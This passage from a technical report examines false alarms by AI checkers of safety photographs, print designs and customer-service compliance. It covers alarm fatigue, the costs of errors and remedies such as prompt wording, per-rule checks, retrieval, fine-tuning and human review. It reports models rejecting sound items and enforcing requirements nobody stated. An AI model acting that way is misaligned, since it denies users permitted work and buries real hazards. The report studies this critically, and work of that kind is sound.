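A model can also read an item correctly and then apply the wrong rule. The clearest evidence comes from text. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could check customer-service conversations against a company's guidelines. They generated 318 conversations and planted violations by secretly changing some of the guidelines the simulated agent followed. For each of the agent's turns, the model had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had broken it.

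The group reviewed 208 errors that GPT-5 made on turns that complied with the guidelines. In 25 of them (12%), GPT-5 enforced a requirement that nobody had stated, such as demanding exact wording when the guideline allowed a paraphrase. In another 25, its reasoning was faulty, and it often invented a link between steps, such as requiring the customer to explicitly confirm one step before the agent moved to the next. The most common error, with 119 cases, was naming the wrong guideline or stage of the conversation. Not all of these were false alarms, because GPT-5 sometimes named the wrong guideline but still correctly said that the agent had complied.

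However, GPT-5 was not over-cautious in general. It gave fully correct answers for about 92% of compliant turns, so its false-alarm rate was at most about 8%, and it missed 16% to 22% of violations, depending on the industry. In 41 of the 256 missed violations that the group reviewed, it accepted something that resembled the required action but didn't satisfy the guideline. For example, it accepted turns in which the agent continued the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a person. No single threshold could correct these errors, because the model was too strict about some rules and too loose about others.

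Checks on images could fail in the same way. A model might reject the 0.9 mm wall because many printers struggle with walls under 1 mm, even though the chart allows 0.8 mm. Asking it to quote the rule and limit it applied would reveal this, if its explanation reflects how it reached the verdict. A more reliable test is to change the limit in the chart and see whether the verdict changes.

### Does safety training cause over-caution?

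A common explanation for these false alarms is that safety training teaches models to warn about everything. This is still a conjecture for false alarms about images, and the related evidence is mixed. It is plausible because penalizing missed dangers more heavily than false alarms would teach a model to use a low threshold for warning.

The strongest support comes from a study of moral dilemmas, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Most of the models tested favored "no", unlike the human participants. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or feedback) and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely source of the bias. But fine-tuning a chatbot also teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and format its answers, so the comparison doesn't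 show that safety training in particular causes the bias. The reversed questions also show that a preference for "no" is different from a preference for rejection.

*RBCorr* (2026) found contrary evidence. All the models it tested on yes/no questions had a moderate preference for "no", but models trained to follow instructions generally spread their answers more evenly than the versions without that training. Instruction training evidently did not create the preference in those models, and it seems to have reduced it.

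Comparing two finished models can't always show where a bias began, because random variation in training also produces differences. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the effects of the initial training on large amounts of text, later fine-tuning and chance. They found that the cognitive biases they studied start in the initial training and that fine-tuning modifies them.

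Training data can change which answer an image-reading model prefers. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VAPR*, attribute the preference for "yes" in models such as LLaVA to training examples that mostly call for affirmative answers. They built a set of 30,000 training examples in which "yes" and "no" were equally common answers to the yes/no questions. Each example paired a correct response with a similar one containing a deliberate error. Models trained on this set to prefer the correct responses said "yes" less often. Unbalanced training examples are therefore enough to explain some biases, even if nobody taught the model to be careful.

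None of these studies measured how safety training affects false alarms about images. A developer could measure this by testing one model just before and just after safety training, using the same sound and faulty items and both wordings of the question. If the training lowered the threshold, the model would reject more items of both kinds under both wordings, but its ability to tell sound items from faulty ones would stay about the same.

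People outside the company usually can't get the earlier version, but they can test whether the stakes affect the verdict by submitting the same drawing with the same printing rules, once as a coat hook and once as an aircraft bracket. If the model rejects the bracket more often, caution about serious failures probably affects its verdicts. That caution may not come from safety training, because the model could have learned it from ordinary engineering texts, where aircraft parts also get more scrutiny than coat hooks.

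## What false alarms cost in use

In Zhou's unedited photographs, Qwen flagged 93% of the scenes with a worker too close to an excavator, but cleared only 11% of the scenes without this violation. Half of all the photographs showed a violation. Violations are usually much rarer on a real site, and a site manager would learn almost nothing from Qwen's warnings.

### How much a warning raises the risk

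Suppose that a site sends Qwen 1,000 photographs, and 50 of them (5%) show a worker in danger. If Qwen's error rates stay the same, the results look like this:

| | Worker in danger (50) | No worker in danger (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen warns | 46 | 841 |
| Qwen does not warn | 4 | 109 |

Only 46 of the 887 warnings (5.2%) are true. Before Qwen looked at a photograph, there was a 5% chance that it showed a worker in danger, so a warning barely changes that chance. Anyone who believed every warning would count about 18 times as many dangerous scenes as there are.

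The formula for precision is easier to read in terms of odds. Dividing the share of photographs that are dangerous and flagged by the share that are safe and flagged gives the odds that a warning is true:

$$\text{odds after a warning} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{specificity}}.$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how many times as often a warning occurs when there is a hazard as when there is none. Qwen's is 0.929/0.886, or about 1.05, so a warning raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to about 1.05:19.

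A warning with a likelihood ratio of 1 carries no information, and a model that rejects everything has a ratio of exactly 1. With only 70 photographs of each kind, the 95% interval for Qwen's ratio runs from about 0.94 to 1.17, so its warnings may carry no information either. The resistor check described at the start has a ratio of 11.6, so if 10% of all resistors are faulty, a rejected one has a 56% chance of being faulty. A warning needs a ratio of 19 to raise a 5% risk to 50%. At its current sensitivity, Qwen would need a false-alarm rate below 5% to reach that ratio, and its actual rate is 89%.

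An all-clear from Qwen may be more useful than a warning, since it would lower the risk from 5% to about 3.2%. But that figure depends on only 13 cleared photographs, 5 of which showed a violation, so it could easily be due to chance.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

There is a serious argument for tolerating many false alarms. Zhou cites official figures showing that 1,034 construction workers died on the job in the United States in 2024, and that 39% of those deaths involved transportation or contact with objects and equipment. Checking a false alarm might take a supervisor a minute, and even a very small chance of danger justifies that minute if a missed hazard could kill someone.

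To find out how small, let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss, and $p$ the probability of a hazard. Warning costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ on average, and not warning costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Warning is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified when the probability of failure is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Most warnings given under this rule will be wrong, but following it is still sensible.

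The rule can justify warning about everything. In the example above, each photograph has a 5% risk before anyone looks at it, which is over the threshold. A site manager with no other information should therefore have all 1,000 photographs checked. But better information makes a large difference. In the next table, a false alarm counts as one unit and a miss as 20. The table includes checkers B and C from the invented example used earlier to compare scores.

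| | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Always warn | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Qwen | 841 | 3.6 | 913 |
| Checker B (95% sensitivity, 70% specificity) | 285 | 2.5 | 335 |
| Checker C (75% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 47.5 | 12.5 | 298 |

Always warning leads to only slightly less loss than never warning, and B and C each lead to about a third as much as either. C has the lowest loss even though it misses a quarter of the hazards. B's loss is lower than C's only if a miss is more than about 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

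A model that warns about every item also adds nothing, even where universal warning is the right policy, because a sign at the gate reading "Danger" would do the same job. Universal warning stops being the right policy when the base rate falls below the threshold. If only 2% of the photographs showed a hazard, always warning would lead to a loss of 980 units, compared with 400 for never warning.

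The seriousness of a failure should affect the threshold for rejecting a part, but not the estimated chance that it will fail. Suppose that a part has a 2% chance of failing, but a model reports 30% because a failure would be serious. An engineer who has already allowed for the seriousness by choosing a threshold of 4.8% will reject the part, even though its actual risk is below the threshold, because the seriousness has been counted twice. If the model had reported 2%, the engineer could have applied any threshold that suited the job, such as a low one for an aircraft bracket or a higher one for a coat hook. A bare "no" is even worse, because the user cannot see or change the threshold the model applied.

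The formula also treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual practice in safety work as a "fail-safe approach", in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses and most of the alarms are false. If people then respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect, each false alarm also makes people more likely to respond too late to a true one or ignore it. The threshold should then be higher than the formula gives, by an amount that depends on how people behave.

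### Experiments with unreliable alarms

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared an aid that gave false alarms with one that missed faults. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Eight students had no aid. The others had a spoken alert that was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect.

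The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. Its sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 20% are close to Qwen's. The aid prone to misses caught only 8 of the 40 faults but gave no false alarms.

| | Students' ability to detect faults ($d'$) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
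| Aid prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

Students whose aid was prone to false alarms but never missed a fault did worse than students with no aid, and worse than students whose aid missed four faults in five. They responded to 93% of the true alerts, but slowly, probably because they checked the gauge first. When the alert was false, they reported a fault 35% of the time.

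The aid prone to false alarms also seems to have made the students worse at the joystick task, even before any alert had sounded. That is surprising, because the aid never missed a fault, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent. The groups were small, and one student's results were excluded, but the differences in detection and response time between the two faulty aids were probably too large to be due to chance.

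More recent experiments with drivers found that false alarms may simply make a warning useless. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed 46 drivers short dashcam videos, each containing a hazard, and asked them to report which side of the road it was on. A series of beeps helped the drivers respond faster, even when it started a tenth of a second after the hazard appeared, and even though a fifth of the videos in that part of the test had no beeps.

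The researchers then tested 48 other drivers with videos, half of which contained no hazard. For one group, 80% of the beeps were correct, and for the other, 50%. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately than without beeps, even though the beeps in the 80% group had a likelihood ratio of 4, which made them far more informative than Qwen's warnings.

Hazards also became less common between the two experiments, so false alarms were not the only change. The drivers were correct about 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe cite simulator studies in which warnings with false-alarm rates above 20% still helped drivers brake sooner. Some of the studies that found false alarms had little effect used eight or fewer per session, whereas this one used at least 20. People may therefore tolerate a few false alarms before they stop paying attention.

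### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Field studies disagree about the cry wolf effect. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts that warned controllers at five facilities of aircraft getting too close together. Forty-seven percent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. The controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on alerts the way someone who can't read an engineering drawing depends on a model's verdict.

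*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system to be false. A finding that controllers cope when half the alerts are false may not apply to a system with such a high rate of false alerts.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for other factors that affect casualties. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people than otherwise expected and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect was about as large as that of warning time. The study suggests that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes. If so, false alarms also lead to deaths, and treating them as a minor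 inconvenience sets the warning threshold too low.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act. They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and matched the answers to local records. The actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and it was unrelated to the share that people thought were false. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

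The survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did, while the casualty study counted deaths and injuries but had no data on how people responded. The survey also covered a limited range of false alarm rates. On average, nearly 90% of the warnings in respondents' counties were false, and for about 30% of respondents all of them were. An earlier national survey that Lim and colleagues review did find that the actual false alarm rate predicted protective action, though it also found no link between the actual rate and the rate people perceived.

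In hospitals, the number of alarms is easier to establish than its effect. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. A later article on the same data, *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, gives the total as more than 2.5 million alarms from 77 beds in a month, or over 1,000 per bed per day. In the 2014 study, trained nurses judged whether 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms were true. The share that were true ranged from 3.3% for one type of abnormal rhythm to 68.7% for another.

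Staff can become less responsive to alarms when they are frequent, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how long staff at three Swedish hospitals took to confirm alarms. In two months the monitors produced 396,011 alarms, most of which signaled a technical problem such as a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed the most severe alarms in 11 seconds and less severe ones in 132 seconds. When there were 128 more alarms per hour, staff took one second longer to confirm the most severe alarms and about 27 seconds longer to confirm less severe ones.

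Staff therefore seem to have kept up their response to the most urgent alarms. They could do this because the monitors used different sounds for different levels of severity, whereas a model that answers only "hazard" or "safe" does not indicate severity. The study could not separate true alarms from false ones, so it measures the effect of frequent alarms in general. In interviews, some staff said they sometimes ignored alarms, and one nurse compared the situation to the boy who cried wolf.

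A correct alarm can also waste time. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites earlier findings that more than 80% of alarms require no clinical action. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A model that correctly reports every trivial hazard in a photograph could have much the same effect as one that reports hazards that aren't there.

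False alarms can impair people's use of a warning system, but they don't always. The risk is probably greatest when false alarms are very frequent and users have no easy way to check them. Zhou expects a model with Qwen's error rates to cause alarm fatigue and lead operators to disable its warnings. That prediction is reasonable, but Zhou did not test it.

### What false alarms cost designers

A designer who believes a false alarm will change a part that was sound. Thickening a 0.9 mm wall that the rules allow adds weight and material, and may leave too little room for the part beside it. If the model rejects every design, it will also reject the new version, so the designer could keep revising the part indefinitely without learning whether any change had helped.

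The designer may instead drop the idea. This matters most at the start of a project, when there are many options and little has been spent on any of them. Picard and colleagues cite expert estimates that early design decisions determine 70–80% of a product's life-cycle costs. When a company screens early concepts, a checker with 70% specificity has a 30% chance of rejecting the best one if that concept is sound.

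Companies may never notice these losses, because when a checker rejects a sound part, nobody makes it and finds out that it would have worked. Faulty parts that pass do get noticed, since the print fails and someone investigates. A company that adjusts its checker only after visible failures will therefore tend to make it stricter over time.

False reports of broken rules take time to check even when nobody believes them. In the printing test, GPT-4V listed 79 broken rules for the faulty parts, but only 14 were correct. If it listed as many for the sound parts and an engineer needed five minutes to check each rule, checking all 158 would take about 13 hours, including 12 on rules that the parts did not break.

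A long list can also hide the real fault. If a model names ten rules and only one is broken, an engineer who checks them in random order must check five or six on average to find the broken one. An engineer who gives up after three false alarms has a 70% chance of missing it.

Building designers already have a similar problem with software that looks for clashes between components. *Engineering as Code* (2026) gives the example of a pipe that is meant to pass through a wall. The software reports a clash because the model of the wall has no opening in it. According to the paper, designers learn to ignore the many false positives, and real violations get lost among them. The paper does not measure how often this happens.

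Some direct evidence comes from programmers, who now often receive AI review comments on their code. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) recalled that the first versions of a review bot were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". In the accompanying survey, 45% of developers frequently saw AI comments that the code's author had not interacted with, and 23% sometimes saw no answer to a comment that they thought needed one. Some of the ignored comments may have been trivial or wrong, and so reasonable to ignore. False alarms also created work for other people, since 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate comments so that authors would not be misled or annoyed.

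### What developers say about needless caution

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guidelines for model behavior both treat needless caution as a fault. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, counts failing to help as a real downside. Its examples of over-caution include refusing reasonable requests because of unlikely harms and adding unnecessary caveats. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers, and asks models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

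Most of this guidance is about refusals and caveats in conversation. A model that wrongly answers "no" when asked whether a part will print has neither refused nor hedged, so it could follow the guidance and still reject every part. Anthropic's constitution also asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs, which is more relevant here. A model that gives sound parts an 80% chance of failure does not meet that standard, even if it exaggerates only to be safe.

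## Reducing false alarms without missing real violations

Telling a model to be less strict usually reduces its false alarms, but it also makes the model miss more violations. A remedy should therefore count as an improvement only if it raises fewer false alarms than the old model would with its threshold adjusted to catch the same share of violations.

Suppose that a developer tries two new prompts on checker B from the earlier invented example:

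| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Old prompt's specificity at that sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 95% | 70% | 70% |
| New prompt 1 | 85% | 88% | 87% |
| New prompt 2 | 94% | 85% | 73% |

Prompt 1 has the lower false-alarm rate, but raising B's threshold would have worked almost as well. Only prompt 2 makes B noticeably better at telling sound designs from faulty ones. Prompt 1 may still be useful if B gives only verdicts, so nobody can adjust its threshold directly, and if false alarms are harmful enough to justify the extra misses.

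The last column relies on signal detection theory's assumption of bell curves. If the model gives scores, the tester can move the threshold on those scores and doesn't need that assumption. Neither method works on the verdicts of a model that rejects everything, because those verdicts don't show whether it can tell sound parts from faulty ones. A remedy for such a model must at least make it clear a larger share of the sound parts than of the faulty ones. If the model now clears 40% of each, the remedy has done no better than overturning rejections at random.

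Zhou used the equal-sensitivity standard in the excavator study, where only the steering that depended on a distance classifier passed.

### Wording and answer options

The easiest remedy is to change the question. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) tested how this affects models' preference for answering "no". The tests used four text models and seven sets of general-knowledge, research and reasoning questions, with no images.

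Each question came in two forms. One asked for "yes" or "no", and the other asked the model to choose between two options with the same meanings. For each form, let $\Delta$ be the model's accuracy on questions whose right answer is "no" minus its accuracy on those whose right answer is "yes". The *negative bias score* is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{yes/no}} - \Delta_{\text{options}}\right).$$

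If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often and the model always picks one of them, the score is the extra share of "no" answers that the yes/no form produces. A score of 0.21 means 21 percentage points more "no" answers.

Song and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether each model could answer them from memory. The bias was strongest where it could not, with a positive score in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and question set. These are the average scores for such questions, in percentage points, worked out from the published accuracy gaps:

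| | Plain question | With background text | With "I don't know" option | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 9 | 13 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 10 | −1 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | −4 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 7 | 5 | 24 |

Llama's first score should perhaps be 35, because the paper's results for the separate question sets give a lower average. When the models had the right answer in memory, the plain scores were only 14 for Llama, 11 for Qwen and 5 for GPT-4o. Background text and the "I don't know" option greatly reduced the bias in the three models that had it.

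Song and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning usually amplifies the bias. This is clearest for GPT-4o, whose accuracy gap on yes/no questions rose from 27 to 42 points, and Mistral, whose gap rose from 6 to 33. Qwen's gap fell from 83 to 79, and its score rose only because reasoning removed a bias towards "no" in the other form of the question.

One of their examples suggests how reasoning can do harm. Asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto, GPT-4o correctly answered "yes". When it reasoned first, it named the author, said it knew of no widely available information that he had attended, and answered "no". A model checking a part could similarly treat "I cannot confirm that this wall is thick enough" as a violation. But in Huang's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning greatly reduced the preference for "no".

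The "I don't know" option also removes correct "no" answers, which in a compliance check are violations caught. On questions that Qwen could answer from memory, the option led it to withdraw 69% of its wrong "no" answers but also 60% of its correct ones. GPT-4o withdrew 16% and 7%, respectively. On questions that Qwen could not answer from memory, it withdrew 94% of both kinds, no better than withdrawing answers at random. Losing correct answers is acceptable if a person then checks the undecided items, but counting those items as passes would let violations through.

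A simpler change is to keep "yes" and "no" but label them (A) and (B), so that the model answers with a letter. This reduced the lean towards "no" in most cases and raised the F1 score for every model except Mistral.

Prompt wording also affects the accuracy of image-reading models. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, asked LLaVA-1.5 7B whether photographs complied with safety rules, with "not applicable" as a third answer. Asking the model to judge a photograph "against" a rule instead of "according to" it raised accuracy from 39% to 46%. The best prompt reached 67%, but always answering "not applicable" would have scored about 60%. A prompt that told the model to think before answering scored 67%, compared with 65% for a similar prompt without that step.

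For the printing test, these results suggest offering three lettered answers: the part meets every rule, it breaks at least one, or the drawing doesn't show enough to tell. The prompt should also allow an empty list of broken rules. If GPT-4V answered "no" because it couldn't read the drawings, these changes might help a good deal, but the main evidence for them comes from text, not drawings.

### One rule at a time

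Another approach is to ask the model about each rule separately and have it state the measured value, the limit and how they compare before it gives a verdict. The evidence for this proposal is indirect.

Suppose that a wall is 0.9 mm thick and the rule requires at least 0.8 mm. A plain "no" would hide the model's mistake, but the longer answer shows it:

| Thickness stated | Limit stated | Comparison | Verdict | What went wrong |
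|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.9 ≥ 0.8 | Complies | Nothing |
| 0.6 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.6 < 0.8 | Violation | The model misread the drawing |
| 0.9 mm | 1.0 mm | 0.9 < 1.0 | Violation | The model applied a stricter limit |
| 0.9 mm | 0.8 mm | 0.9 ≥ 0.8 | Violation | The verdict contradicts the comparison |
| Not shown | 0.8 mm | None | Cannot tell | The drawing lacks the dimension |

A short program can look up the limit and compare the wall's thickness with it, which prevents the mistakes in the third and fourth rows. The model then only has to find the wall and read its thickness.

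Asking about each rule separately also keeps small doubts from adding up. The checker that rejected a whole part because it was only 93% sure about each of ten rules would pass that part if asked about the rules one by one. But this partly just lowers the threshold for passing a part. If the doubts are justified, about half of the parts it passes will break a rule.

False alarms can also add up across checks. If each of ten checks has a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, about 40% of sound parts will fail at least one. The developer therefore has to test the verdict on the whole part, even if each check looks accurate on its own.

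The earlier tests on building-site photographs gave mixed evidence on whether asking about one rule at a time helps.

### Measuring with software

A model's stated measurement can be inaccurate. If its readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm around the true thickness, it will read a 0.9 mm wall as thinner than 0.8 mm about one time in six.

Calculating a quantity with software can be far more accurate than having the model estimate it from an image. Picard and colleagues asked GPT-4V what fraction of a structure was material. The target was 0.40. GPT-4V estimated about 0.65 from the image but got 0.385 when it used code. If a rule had capped the fraction at 0.50, the visual estimate would have caused a false alarm and the calculated value would not. This is only one example, and an easy one for software, which can count pixels. Measuring a wall in a drawing is harder because the program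 must first find the wall.

A 3D model file removes much of that difficulty. The system built by Du and colleagues calculates a part's size, surface area and volume, looks for defects in the file, and compares six ways of placing the part on the print bed. Each placement gets a score, and the lowest is best:

$$S = 0.58\,R_{\text{support}} + 0.16\min\!\left(1, \tfrac{R_{\text{slender}}}{10}\right) + 0.12\,\bigl(1-\min(1,R_{\text{base}})\bigr) + 0.14\,R_{\text{height}}.$$

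$R_{\text{support}}$ is the share of the surface that faces down and is nearly horizontal. $R_{\text{slender}}$ is the height divided by the narrower horizontal span, and $R_{\text{base}}$ is the share of the part's footprint that touches the bed. $R_{\text{height}}$ is the height divided by the part's largest dimension. Fixed rules turn high values into warnings, and a language model uses the warnings to give an overall verdict and advice.

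Anyone can inspect and adjust such rules, unlike a model's impression of a picture. But a rule that triggers too easily would replace the model's false alarms with the software's, and a long list of warnings might make the model more likely to reject a design.

With this system, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite chose a suitable material 90% of the time, compared with 37.5% alone. The system also supplied structured information about materials and printers, which probably explains much of the gain. Choosing a material is a different task from deciding whether a sound part will print, so the result is only indirect evidence about false alarms.

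### Finding the relevant rule text

A model may reject a sound design because it doesn't have the rule. Naghavi Khanghah and colleagues addressed this in MCERF, their system for answering the questions in DesignQA. MCERF treats each page of the rulebook as an image instead of extracting its text, which keeps headings, tables and figures in place. It divides each page into patches, compares every word of the question with every patch, and picks the pages with the best matches.

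MCERF was much better than a simple text search at finding rules. When GPT-5-mini had to quote a rule word for word, its F1 score for matching words was 0.14 with the text search and 0.93 with MCERF.

The group reports only accuracy for the compliance questions. The earlier calculation of the best version's possible error rates works for the other versions too, and gives these ranges for GPT-5-mini on the questions about dimensions:

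| | Accuracy | Possible specificity | Possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rulebook | 30% | 0–45% | 23–45% |
| Simple text search | 63% | 45–95% | 48–73% |
| MCERF's page search | 77% | 65–100% | 65–83% |
| The same, with more reasoning | 80% | 70–100% | 70–85% |
| The same, with the image also described in text | 82% | 73–100% | 73–86% |

The best version of MCERF must therefore have cleared far more compliant drawings than GPT-5-mini did without the rulebook. This fits the finding that models tend to answer "no" when they lack knowledge, although some of the answers without the rulebook may have been unusable. It is unknown whether the best version raised fewer false alarms than the simple search. Its balanced accuracy was at least as high, whatever the split between false alarms and misses, but accuracy alone can't show how the two would compare at the same sensitivity.

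The last row is the closest test of writing down values before giving a verdict. A model first described the drawing and four enlarged, overlapping sections of it in text, then GPT-5-mini answered using both the text and the drawing. It got only about two more questions right than with more reasoning alone. On the 16 questions about functional performance, it got 15 right instead of 13. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

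Some other reasonable ideas didn't help. Combining the answers from five runs scored 75% on the dimension questions, slightly less than a single run. Repetition can reduce random errors, but it won't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Using software to cut the drawing into its most informative regions reduced accuracy from 80% to 43%, because it sometimes separated or removed important details.

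Search can also miss the relevant page. GPT-4o with the entire rulebook scored 83%, slightly more than any version of MCERF. If the rulebook is short enough, supplying all of it is safer, although it costs more.

### Fine-tuning on labeled images

Fine-tuning can teach a model how a particular set of rules applies to photographs. Ng and colleagues collected 3,006 images of traffic, construction and warehouses, and paired each with five sets of rules. People labeled each pair as complied, violated or not applicable. They then trained about 0.3% of LLaVA's parameters on these examples.

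They also tried to save labeling work. In this version, people labeled only the cases where the model had low confidence or gave different answers to two prompts, and the model's own answers served as labels for the rest. These are the accuracies on images not used for training. The first row assumes that the test images had the same mix of labels as the full set:

| | Traffic | Construction | Warehouse |
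|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not applicable" | 59% | 67% | 56% |
| Before fine-tuning | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| About 4,000 human labels | 90% | 91% | 83% |
| 1,054 to 1,362 human labels, plus the model's own | 89% | 90% | 90% |

The gains are large, but the published scores don't show how much came from fewer false alarms and how much from fewer misses. About 15% of the construction pairs were violations. The model trained on about 4,000 human labels could have flagged about 11% of the pairs without a violation, if all its errors were false alarms, or missed roughly 60% of the violations, if nearly all were misses.

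The labor-saving method could also preserve over-caution. If a model confidently reports a violation under both prompts, no person checks the image, so a false alarm may become a training label. People should therefore also label a random sample of the images that received confident answers.

Two features of the training data could create new false alarms. Ng and colleagues removed clauses containing words such as "except" or "unless" to make the rules clearer, so a model trained on them may mistake a legal exception for a violation. They also found the images by searching stock-photo sites for particular rules, and about half the images for each rule type showed a violation. A model trained on these images may predict violations too often on an ordinary site. Training on photographs from the site's own cameras, including near misses, should reduce this risk.

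### Changing internal states

A developer with access to a model's internals can try to correct it without retraining. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* describes a correction aimed at missed hazards, but its comparison with a shifted threshold is also a useful example for false alarms.

The researchers first tested whether three models had seen the hazards they failed to flag. For 61 of 78 unsafe images judged safe, the model correctly answered a direct question about the dangerous detail. The researchers then traced activations and found that information about the detail was not passing properly from the image to the text that followed it. To address this, they increased this text's attention to the parts of the image that pushed most strongly towards "unsafe". They chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

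| | No correction | Shifted threshold | Increased attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both images judged correctly (of 180) | 66 | 78 | 93 |
| Missed hazards recovered (of 59 that the models had seen) | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| New false alarms (of 142) | 0 | 12 | 15 |

The correction recovered 14 more hazards than the shifted threshold but also raised three more false alarms. The area under the ROC curve rose for all three models, though by only 0.01 for Gemma-3, so the correction did more than shift the threshold. Simply pushing the models' activations towards "unsafe" left the number of correct pairs at 66.

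The results on a second benchmark are less clear. The correction caught more unsafe images with every model, but also flagged more safe ones. The $d'$ calculated from the published counts rose from 1.04 to 1.26 for Gemma-3 and from 1.24 to 1.38 for InternVL3, but fell from 1.50 to 1.35 for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen's figures depend on only 5 false alarms before the correction and 12 after, so the fall may be due to chance.

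This correction increases false alarms, so an over-cautious model would need a different one. The results suggest that targeted changes can improve discrimination, but these changes require open models and considerable expertise, so the other remedies are a better first step for most users.

### Human review of flagged items

A reviewer who checks only the items a model flags can dismiss false alarms but cannot recover violations the model missed. Sensitivity after review is the model's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its correct warnings that the reviewer upholds, so it cannot exceed the model's own.

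Suppose checker B screens 1,000 photographs, 50 of which show a hazard. It flags about 47 of the hazards and 285 safe scenes. If a reviewer upholds 95% of the correct warnings and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 45 correct warnings and 29 false ones remain. Sensitivity falls from 95% to 90%, and the false-alarm rate falls from 30% to 3%. Raising B's threshold to reach the same sensitivity would leave a false-alarm rate of 19%, so the review easily meets the standard, though it requires checking more than 300 photographs.

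Having a reviewer check only the flagged photographs saves little work when the model flags almost everything. With Qwen's error rates from the excavator study, the reviewer would have to look at 887 of the 1,000 photographs, and a model that rejects everything would leave all 1,000 to check.

Alarm fatigue may also affect the reviewer, since most warnings are false even with B. It would help for the reviewer to judge the photograph before reading the model's explanation, as when labeling a test set.

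Someone should also check a sample of the photographs the model cleared, but this is a slow way to find rare misses. B clears about 667 photographs, only two or three of which show a hazard, so a random sample of 100 would usually contain none. Mixing in photographs with known hazards tests both the model and the reviewer much faster.

### An acceptance check

Before adopting a remedy, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same set of fresh items and compare their rates of false alarms and missed violations. The items must be fresh because someone who tries twelve prompts and keeps the best is partly choosing the one that happened to suit the items used to test them.

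Suppose that the developer tests prompt 2 on 100 new sound designs and 100 new faulty ones:

| | Both versions right | Only the old one right | Only the new one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound designs | 66 | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| Faulty designs | 93 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Specificity rises from 70% to 85%, and sensitivity falls from 95% to 94%. The two versions disagree on 23 sound designs, and the new one is right about 19 of them. If they were equally good at clearing sound designs, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand.

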